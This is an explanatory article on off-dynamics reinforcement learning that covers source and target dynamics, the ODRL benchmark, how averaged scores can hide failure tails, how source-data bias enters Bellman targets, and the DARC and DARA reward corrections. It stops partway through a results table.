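# Off-dynamics reinforcement learning: how methods use source-domain data, and how average gains can hide severe failures

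## What is off-dynamics reinforcement learning, and what is a failure tail?

Off-dynamics reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains a decision-making program for one environment with data that come mostly from another. Reinforcement learning works by trial and error: the program acts, receives rewards, and gradually learns to choose the actions that earn more. This takes a great deal of experience, and collecting it on a real robot or road is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. Engineers therefore use a simulator, or old recordings from a similar machine. But the simulator or the other machine responds differently to the same actions. A simulated floor may grip better than the real one, or the other machine may have a joint that turns freely where the target robot's joint sticks.

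Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020) named the problem in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*. They illustrate it with a driving style that suits a dry racetrack but is catastrophic on ice. A driver with that style may still have a good average over many roads if few of them are icy. A method's *failure tail* is the worst part of its distribution of results, which can be very bad even when the average is strong.

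### The learning problem

*Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (Hemo, Sefi and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case, in which a four-legged robot has to learn to walk. The robot gathers experience in the physical world, and a much faster simulator that models friction, gravity or contact forces incorrectly supplies more.

The usual mathematical description is a *Markov decision process*. At each step the robot is in a state s, which lists its joint positions and velocities, and takes an action a, which is a set of motor commands. The *dynamics* P(s′ | s, a) give the probability of each next state s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The reward r(s, a) is a number, such as the distance covered in that step. Each episode starts in a state drawn from a distribution ρ₀, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes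 later rewards count for less. One recorded step (s, a, r, s′) is a *transition*.

A *policy* π(a | s) is the robot's rule for choosing actions. Its *return* is the discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and the goal is to find a policy with the highest possible expected return. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

Most of the algorithms discussed below work through estimates of future return. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards under the policy. The state-action value function Q(s, a) is the same quantity for a robot that first takes action a and follows the policy after that. The learner cannot observe these values directly, so it pulls its estimate of Q(s, a) towards a *Bellman target*:

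y = r + γV(s′)

Suppose a step earns a reward of 1 and leaves the robot upright, in a state with an estimated value of 50. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5. If the robot's foot slips during the same step and it lands in a state worth 10, the target is 10.9. The state, action and reward are the same in both cases, and the targets differ only because of the next state, which the dynamics determine.

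### Source and target domains

The *source domain* is the environment with plentiful data, and the *target domain* is the one where the policy will be used and judged. In the standard formulation, the two share their states, actions, rewards, starting distribution and discount factor, and differ only in their dynamics, P_src and P_tar. This difference is called the *dynamics shift*. *ODRL* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines the task as using sufficient source data and a limited budget of target data to do better in the target domain, regardless of performance in the source domain.

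Dynamics covers more than friction and gravity. Eysenbach and colleagues disabled a joint in three simulated robots, and in a fourth task they put an obstacle behind a running robot only in the target domain. On all four tasks, a policy trained only in the source domain did considerably worse in the target domain than the best policy trained there. They also treated the rule for ending an episode as part of the dynamics. Their simulated humanoid was trained in a source domain where it could fall without consequence, while in the target domain a fall ended the episode.

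Two older approaches to the same gap change the simulator. System identification tunes its parameters to match reality, and domain randomisation varies them so that the policy has to work in many versions of the simulator. Off-dynamics methods mostly leave the source domain as it is and change how the learner uses its data.

Either domain can be *online*, meaning that the learner can act in it during training, or *offline*, meaning that the learner has only a fixed set of recorded transitions from it. Lyu and colleagues' benchmark, ODRL, covers all four combinations.

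| Source–target | What the learner has in the robot example | Training budget in ODRL |
|---|---|---|
| Online–online | A running simulator and occasional real walks | 1 million source steps, 100,000 target steps |
| Offline–online | A stored simulator log and occasional real walks | 1 million learning updates, 100,000 target steps |
| Online–offline | A running simulator and a small log of real walks | 500,000 learning updates, 500,000 source steps |
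| Offline–offline | Two stored logs | 500,000 learning updates, no new steps |

The offline–offline case is the strictest because the learner cannot interact with either environment, and several 2026 papers focus on it. *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes a target dataset far smaller than the source dataset. *Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that there is often too little target data to train a robust policy, but that source transitions that are unlikely under the target dynamics can make performance worse.

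### Implicit Q-learning

Offline learning has a problem even without a dynamics shift. The textbook Bellman target uses the value of the best action in the next state. If the dataset contains no example of that action, its estimated value is a guess, and because the learner picks the highest estimate, it tends to pick guesses that are too high. An online learner would try the action and correct its estimate, but an offline learner can't.

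Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoid the problem by never evaluating an action outside the dataset. Many later comparisons build on their algorithm, IQL. It fits three functions:

1. A state value V(s), fitted to the values Q(s, a) of the recorded actions by *expectile regression*. This is least squares with unequal weights: the squared error carries weight τ when Q(s, a) lies above V(s) and 1 − τ when it lies below.
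2. A state-action value Q(s, a), fitted by ordinary least squares to the Bellman target r + γV(s′).
3. A policy that imitates the recorded actions, with weight exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))), so that it copies better actions more strongly. The constant β sets how much more.

If a state has two equally common recorded actions, worth 10 and 20, then τ = 0.5 gives a fitted value of 15, their average. With τ = 0.7 the value is 17, and with τ = 0.9 it is 19. Raising τ therefore moves V(s) towards the value of the best recorded action without searching over unrecorded ones. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes from IQL that offline learning can improve on its data without maximising over actions that the data do not support.

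The first two fits are separate because a high target may come from a good action or from a lucky transition, and the robot controls only the action. The second fit therefore takes a plain average over next states. In a single domain, this average reflects the true dynamics.

Lyu and colleagues also test *pooled training*, which runs IQL on source and target data together without correcting for the shift. Each update uses 128 transitions from each domain, so the *source weight*, the share of the training signal that comes from source data, is one half. The average over next states then mixes the two domains' dynamics.

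### The ODRL benchmark

Before 2024, researchers usually tested their methods in environments they had made themselves, so claims that one method was better than another were hard to compare. ODRL provides a common set of tasks. In each, the unmodified environment is the source domain and a modified version is the target domain.

The largest group is locomotion, with four robots simulated in the physics engine MuJoCo: Ant, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Each robot has 20 target domains, which makes 80 in all:

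- **Friction** (4 per robot): all friction components are 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5 times their source values.
- **Gravity** (4 per robot): its strength is 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5 times the source value, and its direction stays the same.
- **Kinematic** (6 per robot): a joint has a smaller range of rotation, as if partly broken. Ant's hip joint, for example, turns 30 degrees either way in the source domain and 24, 15 or 6 degrees at the easy, medium and hard levels.
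- **Morphology** (6 per robot): a limb or the torso has a different size. Ant's legs shrink to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2 times their original size.

The maze tasks, called AntMaze, change the wall layout but not the robot. There are three maze sizes with six layouts each, and the robot is rewarded only at the goal. The hand-manipulation tasks use Adroit, a simulated robotic hand with 24 degrees of freedom that has to twirl a pen, open a door, hammer a nail or move a ball. The target domains either reduce the range of motion of the index finger and thumb or shorten every finger except the thumb, in both cases to a half, a quarter or an eighth of the original. Across the four hand tasks, these changes add 24 target domains.

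For offline locomotion experiments, the source data come from D4RL, an older collection with six grades of dataset, ranging from random to expert. ODRL supplies the target data in three grades: random, medium and expert. Each target dataset holds only 5,000 transitions for locomotion and manipulation, and 10,000 for the mazes. Since episodes last at most 1,000 steps, 5,000 transitions may contain only five episodes. The datasets are deliberately small because, with a large target dataset, existing offline algorithms could learn a good policy without a source domain.

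A *setting* is one combination of robot or task, shift, source dataset and target dataset. With 80 locomotion shifts, six source grades and three target grades, there are 1,440 possible offline–offline settings. Nobody runs them all, and Lyu and colleagues themselves tried four locomotion shifts in the offline–offline case. The choice of settings can change a paper's average considerably.

To put different robots on one scale, ODRL uses a *normalised score*:

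NS = 100 × (J_π − J_r) / (J_e − J_r)

Here J_π is the learned policy's return in the target domain, and J_r and J_e are the returns of a random and an expert policy. If the random policy earns 100 and the expert 4,100, a policy that earns 2,100 scores 50. A loss of 20 points is a fifth of the gap between the random and expert returns. Scores can fall below 0 or rise above 100.

Later work has kept much of this design. *Target-Aligned Bellman Backup for Cross-domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses 5,000 target transitions per task and the same kind of score. *Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation via Selective Transition Correction* (2026) takes its friction, gravity and morphology shifts from ODRL and reports means and standard deviations over five training runs. Both papers also keep a limitation of the earlier design, in which the source and target domains are both simulated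 and each target domain has a single kind of shift, whereas a real robot may face several at once.

### Three places where a failure tail can occur

A published score is often an average of averages, and each averaging step can hide a failure tail. Researchers run a trained policy for several episodes and average the returns. They repeat the training with different random seeds, which change the network's starting weights and the order of the data, and average again. Then they average over settings.

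The first tail consists of the worst episodes of a single policy. For example, a robot might cross a room nineteen times and fall on the twentieth. This tail matters to whoever operates the robot. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, measure this risk separately from the risk across training runs. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) applies the same idea to trained agents that defend computer networks.

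The same code can produce a good policy with one training seed and a useless one with another. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained two standard online algorithms 100 times on each of 59 tasks. On a pendulum swing-up task, about 30% of the runs of one algorithm, PPO, failed, and the usual summary of mean plus or minus one standard deviation did not extend low enough to include the failed runs. Standard errors and confidence intervals are even less suitable, because they describe uncertainty about the mean and shrink as runs are added, even if the runs differ widely. An experiment with only five seeds can also miss the failures entirely, since if 30% of runs fail, there is a 17% chance (0.7⁵) that all five succeed.

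Tanaka and Mahmood regard this variation as less serious in offline learning, where a bad run endangers nobody during training. That is fair about training, but safe training helps only if someone can test the policies and discard the bad ones before use. Hemo and colleagues point out that offline learners cannot check their policies in the real environment during training, which makes it hard to decide when to stop training or which model to keep.

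The third tail is across settings. A method may do well on most shifts but fail in every episode and with every seed when, say, gravity is five times stronger. Its standard deviation in that setting can be tiny because all the runs fail alike. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that most published benchmark results compare means or medians across tasks, often from a handful of runs, and neither figure reveals such a collapse. Outside off-dynamics work, Wen, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling*, also assess performance on the worst part of a distribution of tasks. This tail matters especially for off-dynamics methods because an engineer usually faces one particular shift rather than the benchmark's average shift.

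### Measuring gains and losses

The following invented normalised scores compare a new off-dynamics method with two references in eight settings, A to H. *Target-only training* uses the same learner and target data as the new method, but no source data.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target-only training | 40 | 30 | 50 | 20 | 45 | 35 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
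| Pooled training | 55 | 48 | 60 | 42 | 50 | 48 | 25 | 8 | 42 |
| New method | 62 | 55 | 68 | 48 | 57 | 50 | 38 | 14 | 49 |

The *average gain* of the new method over target-only training is 49 − 40 = 9 points. Its *loss rate* is the share of settings in which it scores below the reference, here 2 out of 8 (G and H), or 25%. Its *worst loss* is the largest shortfall in any one setting, here 40 − 14 = 26 points in H.

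*CVaR*, or conditional value at risk, comes from finance and is the average of the worst fixed fraction of results. Chan and colleagues define it as

CVaR_α(X) = E[X | X ≤ VaR_α(X)]

where VaR_α(X), the value at risk, is the α-quantile of X: the level below which a fraction α of the results lie. For α = 0.25 and eight scores, CVaR is the mean of the lowest two. The new method's is (14 + 38)/2 = 26, and that of target-only training is (20 + 30)/2 = 25. By this figure the new method looks marginally safer, although it lost 22 points in G and 26 in H. The two averages come from different settings, since target-only training does worst in B and D. Applied to the differences between the two methods, setting by setting, CVaR is −24. Anyone who reports a CVaR therefore has to state what it averages, and over which of the three tails.

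The choice of reference affects the results just as much. Against pooled training, the new method wins in all eight settings, with an average gain of 7 points and a loss rate of zero. A paper that reported only this comparison would be accurate, but it would omit that in G and H a user would have done better to discard the source data. This is *negative transfer*, a result worse than the learner would have obtained without the source data. A comparison with pooled training cannot reveal it, because pooled training uses the same harmful data. The comparison is still useful for showing whether correcting for the dynamics shift is better than not correcting for it.

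Hemo and colleagues showed this effect in an experiment that estimated the Q-values of a fixed policy for a simulated humanoid. The source data came from a simulator whose gravity had the wrong strength and direction. A source weight of 0.8 reduced the error when target data were scarce, but as target data grew, the error levelled off above that of an estimator that used target data alone. Without the target-only curve, readers could see the early improvement but not that the source data later made the estimates worse.

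Lyu and colleagues list several forms of pooled training among the baselines for ODRL, but none that learns from target data alone. The omission is understandable, because they chose small target datasets that are difficult to learn from alone. But a baseline that is weak on average can still score best where the source data do the most damage. In the invented table, for example, target-only training has the lowest mean of the three but the best score in both G and H.

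## How can source data mislead a learner?

When a learner trains on pooled source and target data, it treats every recorded next state as if the target dynamics had produced it. In a source transition, the state, action and reward are valid in the target domain, but the next state is not, because the source dynamics produced it. The error enters learning through the Bellman target, which the learner computes from that next state.

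### From a wrong next state to a wrong value

For the walking robot described earlier, staying upright gave a Bellman target of 50.5 and slipping gave one of 10.9. If the source floor grips and the target floor does not, the source transition's Bellman target is therefore 39.6 too high. When both domains pay the same reward, the error of a single source transition is

γ |V(s′_src) − V(s′_tar)|

where s′_src is the recorded next state and s′_tar is the state that the same action would have led to in the target domain. *Target-Aligned Bellman Backup for Cross-domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* defines this quantity, with an extra term for differences in reward, as the target Bellman error. It depends on the difference in value between the two states, not on the physical distance between them. If the foot lands two centimetres too far forward, the error is negligible on open ground and large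 at the edge of a step. Methods that select source transitions by value build on this distinction.

The error then spreads because the learner builds each estimate on other estimates, which is called *bootstrapping*. If the value of a state is 39.6 too high, the Bellman target for the step leading to it is 0.99 × 39.6 = 39.2 too high. For a state that always leads there, the excess is still 35.8 from ten steps away and 14.5 from a hundred. Updates that use target-domain transitions can also be affected, because the next states are correct but the learner may have learned their values from source data.

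Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One-Step Bellman Alignment Enables Provably Efficient Transfer in Online RL*, distinguish between averaging over next states with the wrong probabilities and using next-state values from the wrong task. The combined error depends on the current value estimates, so it changes between rounds of learning, and a learner cannot subtract it as a fixed correction.

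*Target-Aligned Bellman Backup* illustrates the second fault with a jumping robot. The source robot has a lighter upper body than the target robot. Both lift a leg to the same height and angle, so the two transitions look alike. The source robot then jumps far and lands safely, while the target robot tips forward and falls a few steps later. The recorded next state is nearly correct for the target robot, but a value learned from the source robot's landings is far too high.

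### A bound on the value error

Hemo and colleagues restate a textbook result that limits how far apart the values of one fixed policy π can be in the two domains:

(1 − γ)² E_q[ |V_tar(s) − V_src(s)| ] ≤ γ R_max E_q,π[ ‖P_tar(s, a) − P_src(s, a)‖₁ ]

- q is the long-run distribution of states that the policy visits in the target domain. States that it never reaches there do not count.
- ‖P_tar − P_src‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between the next-state probabilities. It is 0 if the dynamics agree and 2 if they never lead to the same state. E_q,π averages it over the states visited and the actions taken.
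- R_max is the largest possible reward, with 0 as the smallest. It sets the scale.
- γ appears on the right because the dynamics affect a value only through the next state, which the learner discounts by one step.
- (1 − γ)² has the greatest effect. Dividing by it multiplies the right-hand side by the square of 1/(1 − γ), the *effective horizon*, which is 100 steps when γ = 0.99.

The factor 1/(1 − γ) is squared for two reasons. Sending the robot to the wrong next state can cause a value error of up to R_max/(1 − γ), the maximum value of any state. This error recurs at every step and accumulates through bootstrapping, which contributes the second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

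Suppose that R_max = 1 and that 1% of the probability goes to a different next state at every step, so the average difference is 0.02. With γ = 0.9, the average value error is at most 1.8, and the largest possible value is 10. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 198, which is uninformative because no value can exceed 100. The bound is even weaker for deterministic simulators such as MuJoCo, because even a slight change in gravity moves every next state a little. The two distributions then no longer overlap, and the difference is 2, its maximum, almost everywhere. The theorem is therefore more useful for identifying what causes the error than for predicting its size.

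An upper limit on error also doesn't show whether large errors actually occur. Jeong, Shin and colleagues (2026) prove a partial converse in *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner takes a share β of its training data from an incorrect dynamics model. For any limit ε on the model's error, there are environments in which the error in Q is at least γβε/(1 − γ), minus an allowance for ordinary estimation error. Before that allowance is subtracted, doubling the share of wrong data doubles the minimum error in these environments.

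An experiment on six simulated tasks tested how inaccurate transitions affect a learner when they enter its Bellman targets. These transitions came from a learned model rather than a source domain, but source data enter the targets in the same way. A learner that used the model's transitions in its Bellman targets had lower returns on all six tasks than one that kept them out, and the drop was largest on tasks whose dynamics varied.

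### More source data reduces noise but not bias

Source data are still attractive because estimates from a few target transitions are noisy. Suppose a learner estimates the value of one action from four target recordings whose results have a standard deviation of 20. The variance of their average is 20²/4 = 100. The source dataset contains so many recordings of the action that its average has practically no noise, but that average is 10 too high. With source weight w, the expected squared error is

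(1 − w)² × 100 + w² × 10²

With four target recordings, either dataset alone gives an expected squared error of 100, and an equal mixture gives 50. With 100 target recordings, the variance falls to 4, so target data alone give an error of 4, while the equal mixture gives 1 + 25 = 26. Mixing in the source data therefore halves the error with four target recordings but makes it more than six times as large with 100. A source dataset ten times bigger would change neither result, because its noise was already negligible and its average would still be 10 too high. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares this to omitted-variable bias in econometrics, because if a model gets the transitions wrong, the resulting policy is biased at any sample size.

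Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Domain Adaptation for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Samples*, derive a general bound of the same form and use it to choose the weight. They also varied the dynamics gap while keeping the amount of data fixed, using Procgen, a set of video games with generated levels. Each learner had 1,000 target transitions from levels 100–199 and 40,000 source transitions from other level ranges. In the game Miner, the average score of IQL over seven source weights was 3.58 with source levels 0–99, 5.31 with 25–124 and 7.24 with 50–149. This fits the theory, but it is not a clean test of bias, because the last source range shares half its levels with the target, so some of the improvement came from what was in effect extra target data.

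The formula also explains the humanoid experiment by Hemo and colleagues, in which a source weight of 0.8 helped only while target data were scarce. A weight of 0.2 stayed close to the target-only curve throughout. Bias does not always cancel the advantage of extra data. In their hopping-robot and puck-sliding tasks, policies trained with uncorrected mixing did better than those trained on target data alone, although they stopped improving earlier than policies trained with the corrected method.

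The usual dataset sizes make the source weight very high unless someone sets it deliberately. *RIFT* (2026), which follows the ODRL protocol, combines about one million source transitions with 5,000 target transitions. A learner that samples uniformly from the combined data draws about 99.5% of its samples from the source. A batch of 256 contains 1.3 target transitions on average, and more than a quarter of batches contain none.

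The pooled baseline in ODRL avoids this with balanced batches, but the learner may memorise the few target transitions it has. Over 500,000 updates, it uses each target transition about 12,800 times and each source transition about 64 times. Lyu and colleagues cite the risk of overfitting as a reason for shortening training when the target data are offline.

### A shortcut that pays only in the source domain

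A wrong value does harm only if it changes what the robot does. Suppose a robot has two options, each of which ends the episode. The safe action pays 1 in both domains. A shortcut pays 10 in the source domain, but in the target domain the robot falls and the shortcut pays −20. If both datasets contain the shortcut in equal proportion, a learner with source weight w estimates its value as

10w − 20(1 − w) = 30w − 20

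This exceeds the value of the safe action once w is above 0.7.

| Source weight | Estimated value of the shortcut | Chosen action | Actual reward in the target domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | Safe | 1 |
| 0.5 | −5 | Safe | 1 |
| 0.69 | 0.7 | Safe | 1 |
| 0.71 | 1.3 | Shortcut | −20 |
| 0.995 | 9.85 | Shortcut | −20 |

When the source weight goes from 0.69 to 0.71, the learner's estimate for the shortcut rises by 0.6 points, but the reward drops by 21. This happens because the estimate changes smoothly with the weight, while the learner switches from one action to the other at a single point. At 0.69, it already overestimates the shortcut by 20.7 points without losing any reward. At 0.71, it overestimates the shortcut by 21.3 points, and the robot falls every time. An engineer who raised the weight in small steps and watched the average score would get no warning before the drop.

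IQL makes the switch slightly more gradual, because its policy imitates recorded actions in proportion to exp(β(Q − V)) instead of always taking the best one. If both actions are equally common in the data and β = 3, the policy takes the shortcut about 1% of the time at w = 0.65 and about 99% at w = 0.75.

The threshold depends on the payoffs. If the shortcut pays S in the source domain and T in the target domain, and the safe action pays C, the learner switches at

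w = (C − T)/(S − T)

No single weight is safe for all shifts. If the shortcut's reward were 100 in the source domain and still −20 in the target, the threshold would drop from 0.7 to 0.175. Balanced batches, with w = 0.5, would then fail to prevent the fall, although they would prevent it in the original example.

The assumption of equal proportions matters even more. In the 2024 analysis by Chen and colleagues, the learned value of an action is a weighted average of what the two datasets imply, and the weights include how often each dataset contains that action. If the shortcut makes up a fraction p_src of the source data and p_tar of the target data, its effective source weight is

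w p_src / (w p_src + (1 − w) p_tar)

With balanced batches, a shortcut that makes up 5% of the source data and 1% of the target data has an effective weight of 0.83, and the learner takes it. If the target data do not contain the shortcut, the effective weight is 1 for any positive nominal source weight w. Even at w = 0.01, the learner would value the shortcut at 10. This is a realistic danger because a careful operator recording data on an expensive robot avoids the moves that would make it fall.

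### Why optimisation finds the errors

A learner that picks the action with the highest estimated value tends to pick an overestimate, so source-data errors can mislead it even when they are not deliberately placed where they do most harm, as the error in the shortcut example was. This applies to errors from source data as much as to guesses about unrecorded actions. Suppose a learner compares 100 actions of equal true value, and source data introduce a normally distributed error into each estimate, with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. Although the errors average out to zero over all the actions, the action with the highest estimate is overestimated by about 12.5 on average.

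Underestimating an action is usually less harmful than overestimating one. If the source data make a disastrous action look good, the robot takes it, whereas if they make a good action look bad, the robot takes the next best one and loses only the difference in reward between the two.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines this problem precisely. A *world model* is any model of an environment's dynamics, such as a simulator or a trained neural network. Two models are *exploitable* if some policy π earns more than another policy π′ under one model and less under the other. The shortcut and the safe action are such a pair of policies.

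The paper proves that exploitable pairs, meaning two policies that the models rank in opposite orders, are almost unavoidable. Any set that contains a policy and all sufficiently small variations of it also contains an exploitable pair, unless the two models rank every policy in the set identically or one model gives them all the same return. The proof considers small changes to a policy. If one of these changes raises the return under one model and lowers it under the other, the policies before and after the change are an exploitable pair. If no such change exists anywhere in the set, one of the two exceptions must hold. Considering only near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not remove the problem.

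This also applies to pooled training. Lyu and colleagues describe pooling the two datasets as learning in a single mixed domain, where each step follows the source dynamics with probability w and the target dynamics otherwise. Any positive w can therefore produce reversals, although a smaller w brings the mixed dynamics closer to the target dynamics.

The existence of a reversed pair does not mean that the difference is large or that a learner will find it. The paper therefore also asks when large reversals are impossible. Let δ be the total variation distance, half the ‖·‖₁ difference used above, at the state and action where the two models disagree most. Let ε be the largest tolerable reversal, with rewards between 0 and 1. No pair of policies is reversed by more than ε under both models if the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

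H = ½ [ 1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ]

If the tolerance is a tenth of the maximum possible return, δ can be at most 1.2% with an effective horizon of 10 steps and at most 0.11% with 100 steps. No weaker condition of this kind would be enough in every environment, but the proofs assume finitely many states and actions, which real robots do not have.

Even a local mismatch between the domains can mislead a learner. Eysenbach and colleagues give the example of a passage through the centre of a map that is open in the source domain and blocked in the target domain. The domains may agree everywhere else, so the average difference over a dataset is tiny, but a policy trained in the source domain heads for the passage. This is consistent with the value-error bound, which averages over the states the policy visits, including those where the dynamics disagree. *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation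 for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* similarly criticises most earlier methods for treating the mismatch as global, which makes their use of source data too cautious where the domains agree and not cautious enough where they differ.

For the same reason, the size of a shift is a poor predictor of how much it harms performance. When Lyu and colleagues severely restricted Ant's ankle joints, almost all the methods they tested still performed well.

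### Failures with other causes

A policy can also fail when the source and target domains respond identically to every action, because the data may cover too few situations. The medium-expert target dataset in *RIFT* consists of five complete trajectories, two of medium quality and three from an expert. All five training seeds use these same trajectories, so the spread across seeds does not measure how much the results depend on which trajectories were recorded. A situation that arises once in 10,000 steps has a 61% chance of being absent from 5,000 independent recordings, and successive steps of a walking robot are far from independent. More data help only if they come from new situations. Chen and colleagues warn that a large dataset concentrated in a small part of the target domain can still lead to catastrophic performance. Source data can fill such gaps wherever their dynamics are correct,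 so discarding source data may make this kind of failure worse.

Training error does not reveal missing coverage. The *Bellman error* is the difference between a state's estimated value and the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, if the estimate for one state is 99 too high and the estimate for the next is 100 too high, the Bellman error is zero. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the more general result that, on an incomplete dataset, a network can reduce the Bellman error to zero while its value error is arbitrarily large.

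Poor behaviour in the source data can also mislead a learner. Recordings of a robot moving at random contain few examples of good running, however accurate the simulator. *Unifying Value Alignment and Assignment in Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a performance bound that treats this problem separately from the dynamics gap. One term measures how far the best policy that each source dataset supports falls short of the best policy in that source domain. Correcting the dynamics does not reduce this shortfall.

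Lyu and colleagues compared medium-replay, medium and expert source datasets on two tasks, Ant with five times the gravity and Walker2d with half the friction. They found that better source data did not reliably give better results in the target domain. They did not establish why, but one possible explanation is that an expert has already learned to exploit the source dynamics, so its recordings may be full of actions that work only there.

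## How do methods correct the rewards or weights of source data?

A source transition may record a next state that the target dynamics would almost never produce. Correction methods keep that next state but lower either the transition's reward, so that the policy avoids the action, or its weight, so that it counts for less in training. Both approaches must estimate how plausible the recorded next state is in the target domain.

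### DARC: lowering the reward of implausible transitions

In 2020, Eysenbach and colleagues introduced DARC (domain adaptation with rewards from classifiers), on which most later reward corrections build. They begin by writing down which trajectories, or sequences of states and actions, they would like to see in the target domain. The desired probability of a trajectory τ is

p(τ) ∝ ρ₀(s₀) ∏ₜ P_tar(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) exp(Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ))

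The product measures how likely the target dynamics are to produce these states, and the exponential gives more weight to trajectories with high rewards. If two trajectories are equally likely under the target dynamics and one earns 2 points more, the higher-reward trajectory is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable under p.

A policy π that practises in the source domain produces trajectories with a different probability:

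q(τ) = ρ₀(s₀) ∏ₜ P_src(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) π(aₜ | sₜ)

DARC chooses the policy that brings q as close as possible to p. Its measure of distance is the *reverse KL divergence*,

D_KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[log q(τ) − log p(τ)]

which is zero when the two distributions agree. "Reverse" means that the average runs over q, the policy's own trajectories in the source domain, which are cheap to collect. After substitution, the starting distribution cancels and the products become sums. Minimising the divergence is then the same as maximising

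E_q[ Σₜ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) + Δr(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) − log π(aₜ | sₜ) ) ]

where

Δr(s, a, s′) = log P_tar(s′ | s, a) − log P_src(s′ | s, a)

The term −log π rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied and is already part of standard maximum-entropy algorithms such as soft actor-critic (SAC), which Eysenbach and colleagues used. The only new term is Δr, which is zero if a next state is equally likely in both domains, negative if it is more likely in the source, and positive if it is more likely in the target. Its average over the source's next states is −D_KL(P_src ‖ P_tar), which is never positive.

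### Estimating the correction with two classifiers

Nobody knows the two probabilities in Δr, but the correction needs only their ratio. DARC estimates it with two classifiers, which are networks trained to tell target data from source data. One sees the whole transition (s, a, s′) and the other sees only (s, a). By Bayes' rule,

Δr = log [ p(target | s, a, s′) / p(source | s, a, s′) ] − log [ p(target | s, a) / p(source | s, a) ]

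If the first classifier gives a source transition a 10% probability of coming from the target domain, and the second gives its state and action alone a 40% probability, the odds are 0.1/0.9 = 1/9 and 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. Their ratio is 1/6, so the next state is one sixth as likely in the target domain as in the source. Adding the correction Δr = log(1/6) ≈ −1.79 changes a reward of 1 to −0.79.

The second classifier prevents DARC from penalising a transition just because its state and action are rare in the target data. If both classifiers had given 10%, the correction would have been zero. When Eysenbach and colleagues removed the second classifier, performance dropped considerably.

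The corrected Bellman target is r + Δr + γV(s′), which still contains the source's next state. In the earlier example of a robot that grips in the source domain and slips in the target domain, the source transition gave a Bellman target of 50.5, while the correct target was 10.9. A correction of −1.79 lowers 50.5 only to 48.7. DARC's correction is meant to make the transition unattractive, not to make its value correct. The size of the penalty depends on probabilities and not on the consequences of the error, so a misplaced foot receives the same penalty on open ground as at the edge of a step.

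Whether a penalty is large enough depends on the scale of the rewards. In the source domain, the shortcut in the previous section had a reward of 10 and the safe action had a reward of 1, so Δr must be below −9 to make the policy choose the safe action. This requires the shortcut's next state to be at least about 8,100 times less likely in the target domain than in the source domain. If the second classifier outputs 50%, the first must give the target domain a probability below about 0.012%. If all rewards were divided by ten, the next state would only need to be about 2.5 times less likely. DARC's objective has no separate coefficient for Δr, so the reward scale determines the penalty's relative weight.

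During training, DARC usually takes one step in the target domain for every ten in the source domain. Both classifiers learn from both domains, but the policy trains only on source transitions with corrected rewards. Its source weight is therefore 1, and target data influence the policy only through the classifiers. The classifiers can easily memorise so few target transitions, so Eysenbach and colleagues add random noise to the classifiers' inputs. On a simulated arm with a broken joint, DARC performed poorly with little or no noise and with too much.

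The main DARC experiment used the four tasks described earlier. In the three with a disabled joint, the joint was chosen because its loss most hurt a source-trained policy. On three of the four tasks, DARC matched or beat the final return of a policy trained in the target domain, using a fifth to a tenth as much target experience. The experiment used only three seeds, too few to rule out occasional failed runs.

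Two further experiments by Eysenbach and colleagues showed what the correction does. With the arm, they left Δr out of the reward for the first 100,000 steps, and its recorded value fell steadily as the policy learned to use the joint that is broken in the target domain. Once they added Δr to the reward, its value rose and reached zero after about a million steps. With the humanoid, whose target episodes end when it falls, they set the task reward to zero. DARC still learned to stay standing for nearly the whole episode, because it penalised source transitions in which the robot fell and the episode continued.

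### DARA: the same correction on stored data

DARC needs a source environment in which the policy can practise. Liu, Zhang and Wang (2022), in *DARA*, adapted the correction to two fixed datasets. They train the classifiers once, change every source reward to

r + η Δr

and give the corrected source data and the unchanged target data to an ordinary offline algorithm. The coefficient η controls the reliance on source data. Setting it to 0 gives pooled training, and raising it makes the policy avoid source transitions that look implausible in the target domain. A high η does not remove these transitions from training, however. The learner still uses their next states in its Bellman targets.

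The main test used two simulated robots, Hopper and Walker2d, with a different body mass in the source domain. For six offline algorithms and four grades of data, Liu and colleagues compared training on a tenth of the usual D4RL target dataset with and without ten times as much source data. They averaged each result over five seeds. These normalised scores are for one of the algorithms, conservative Q-learning (CQL), which deliberately keeps its value estimates low for actions outside the data:

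| Robot and data grade | Target data only | With uncorrected source data | With DARA |
|---|---|---|---|
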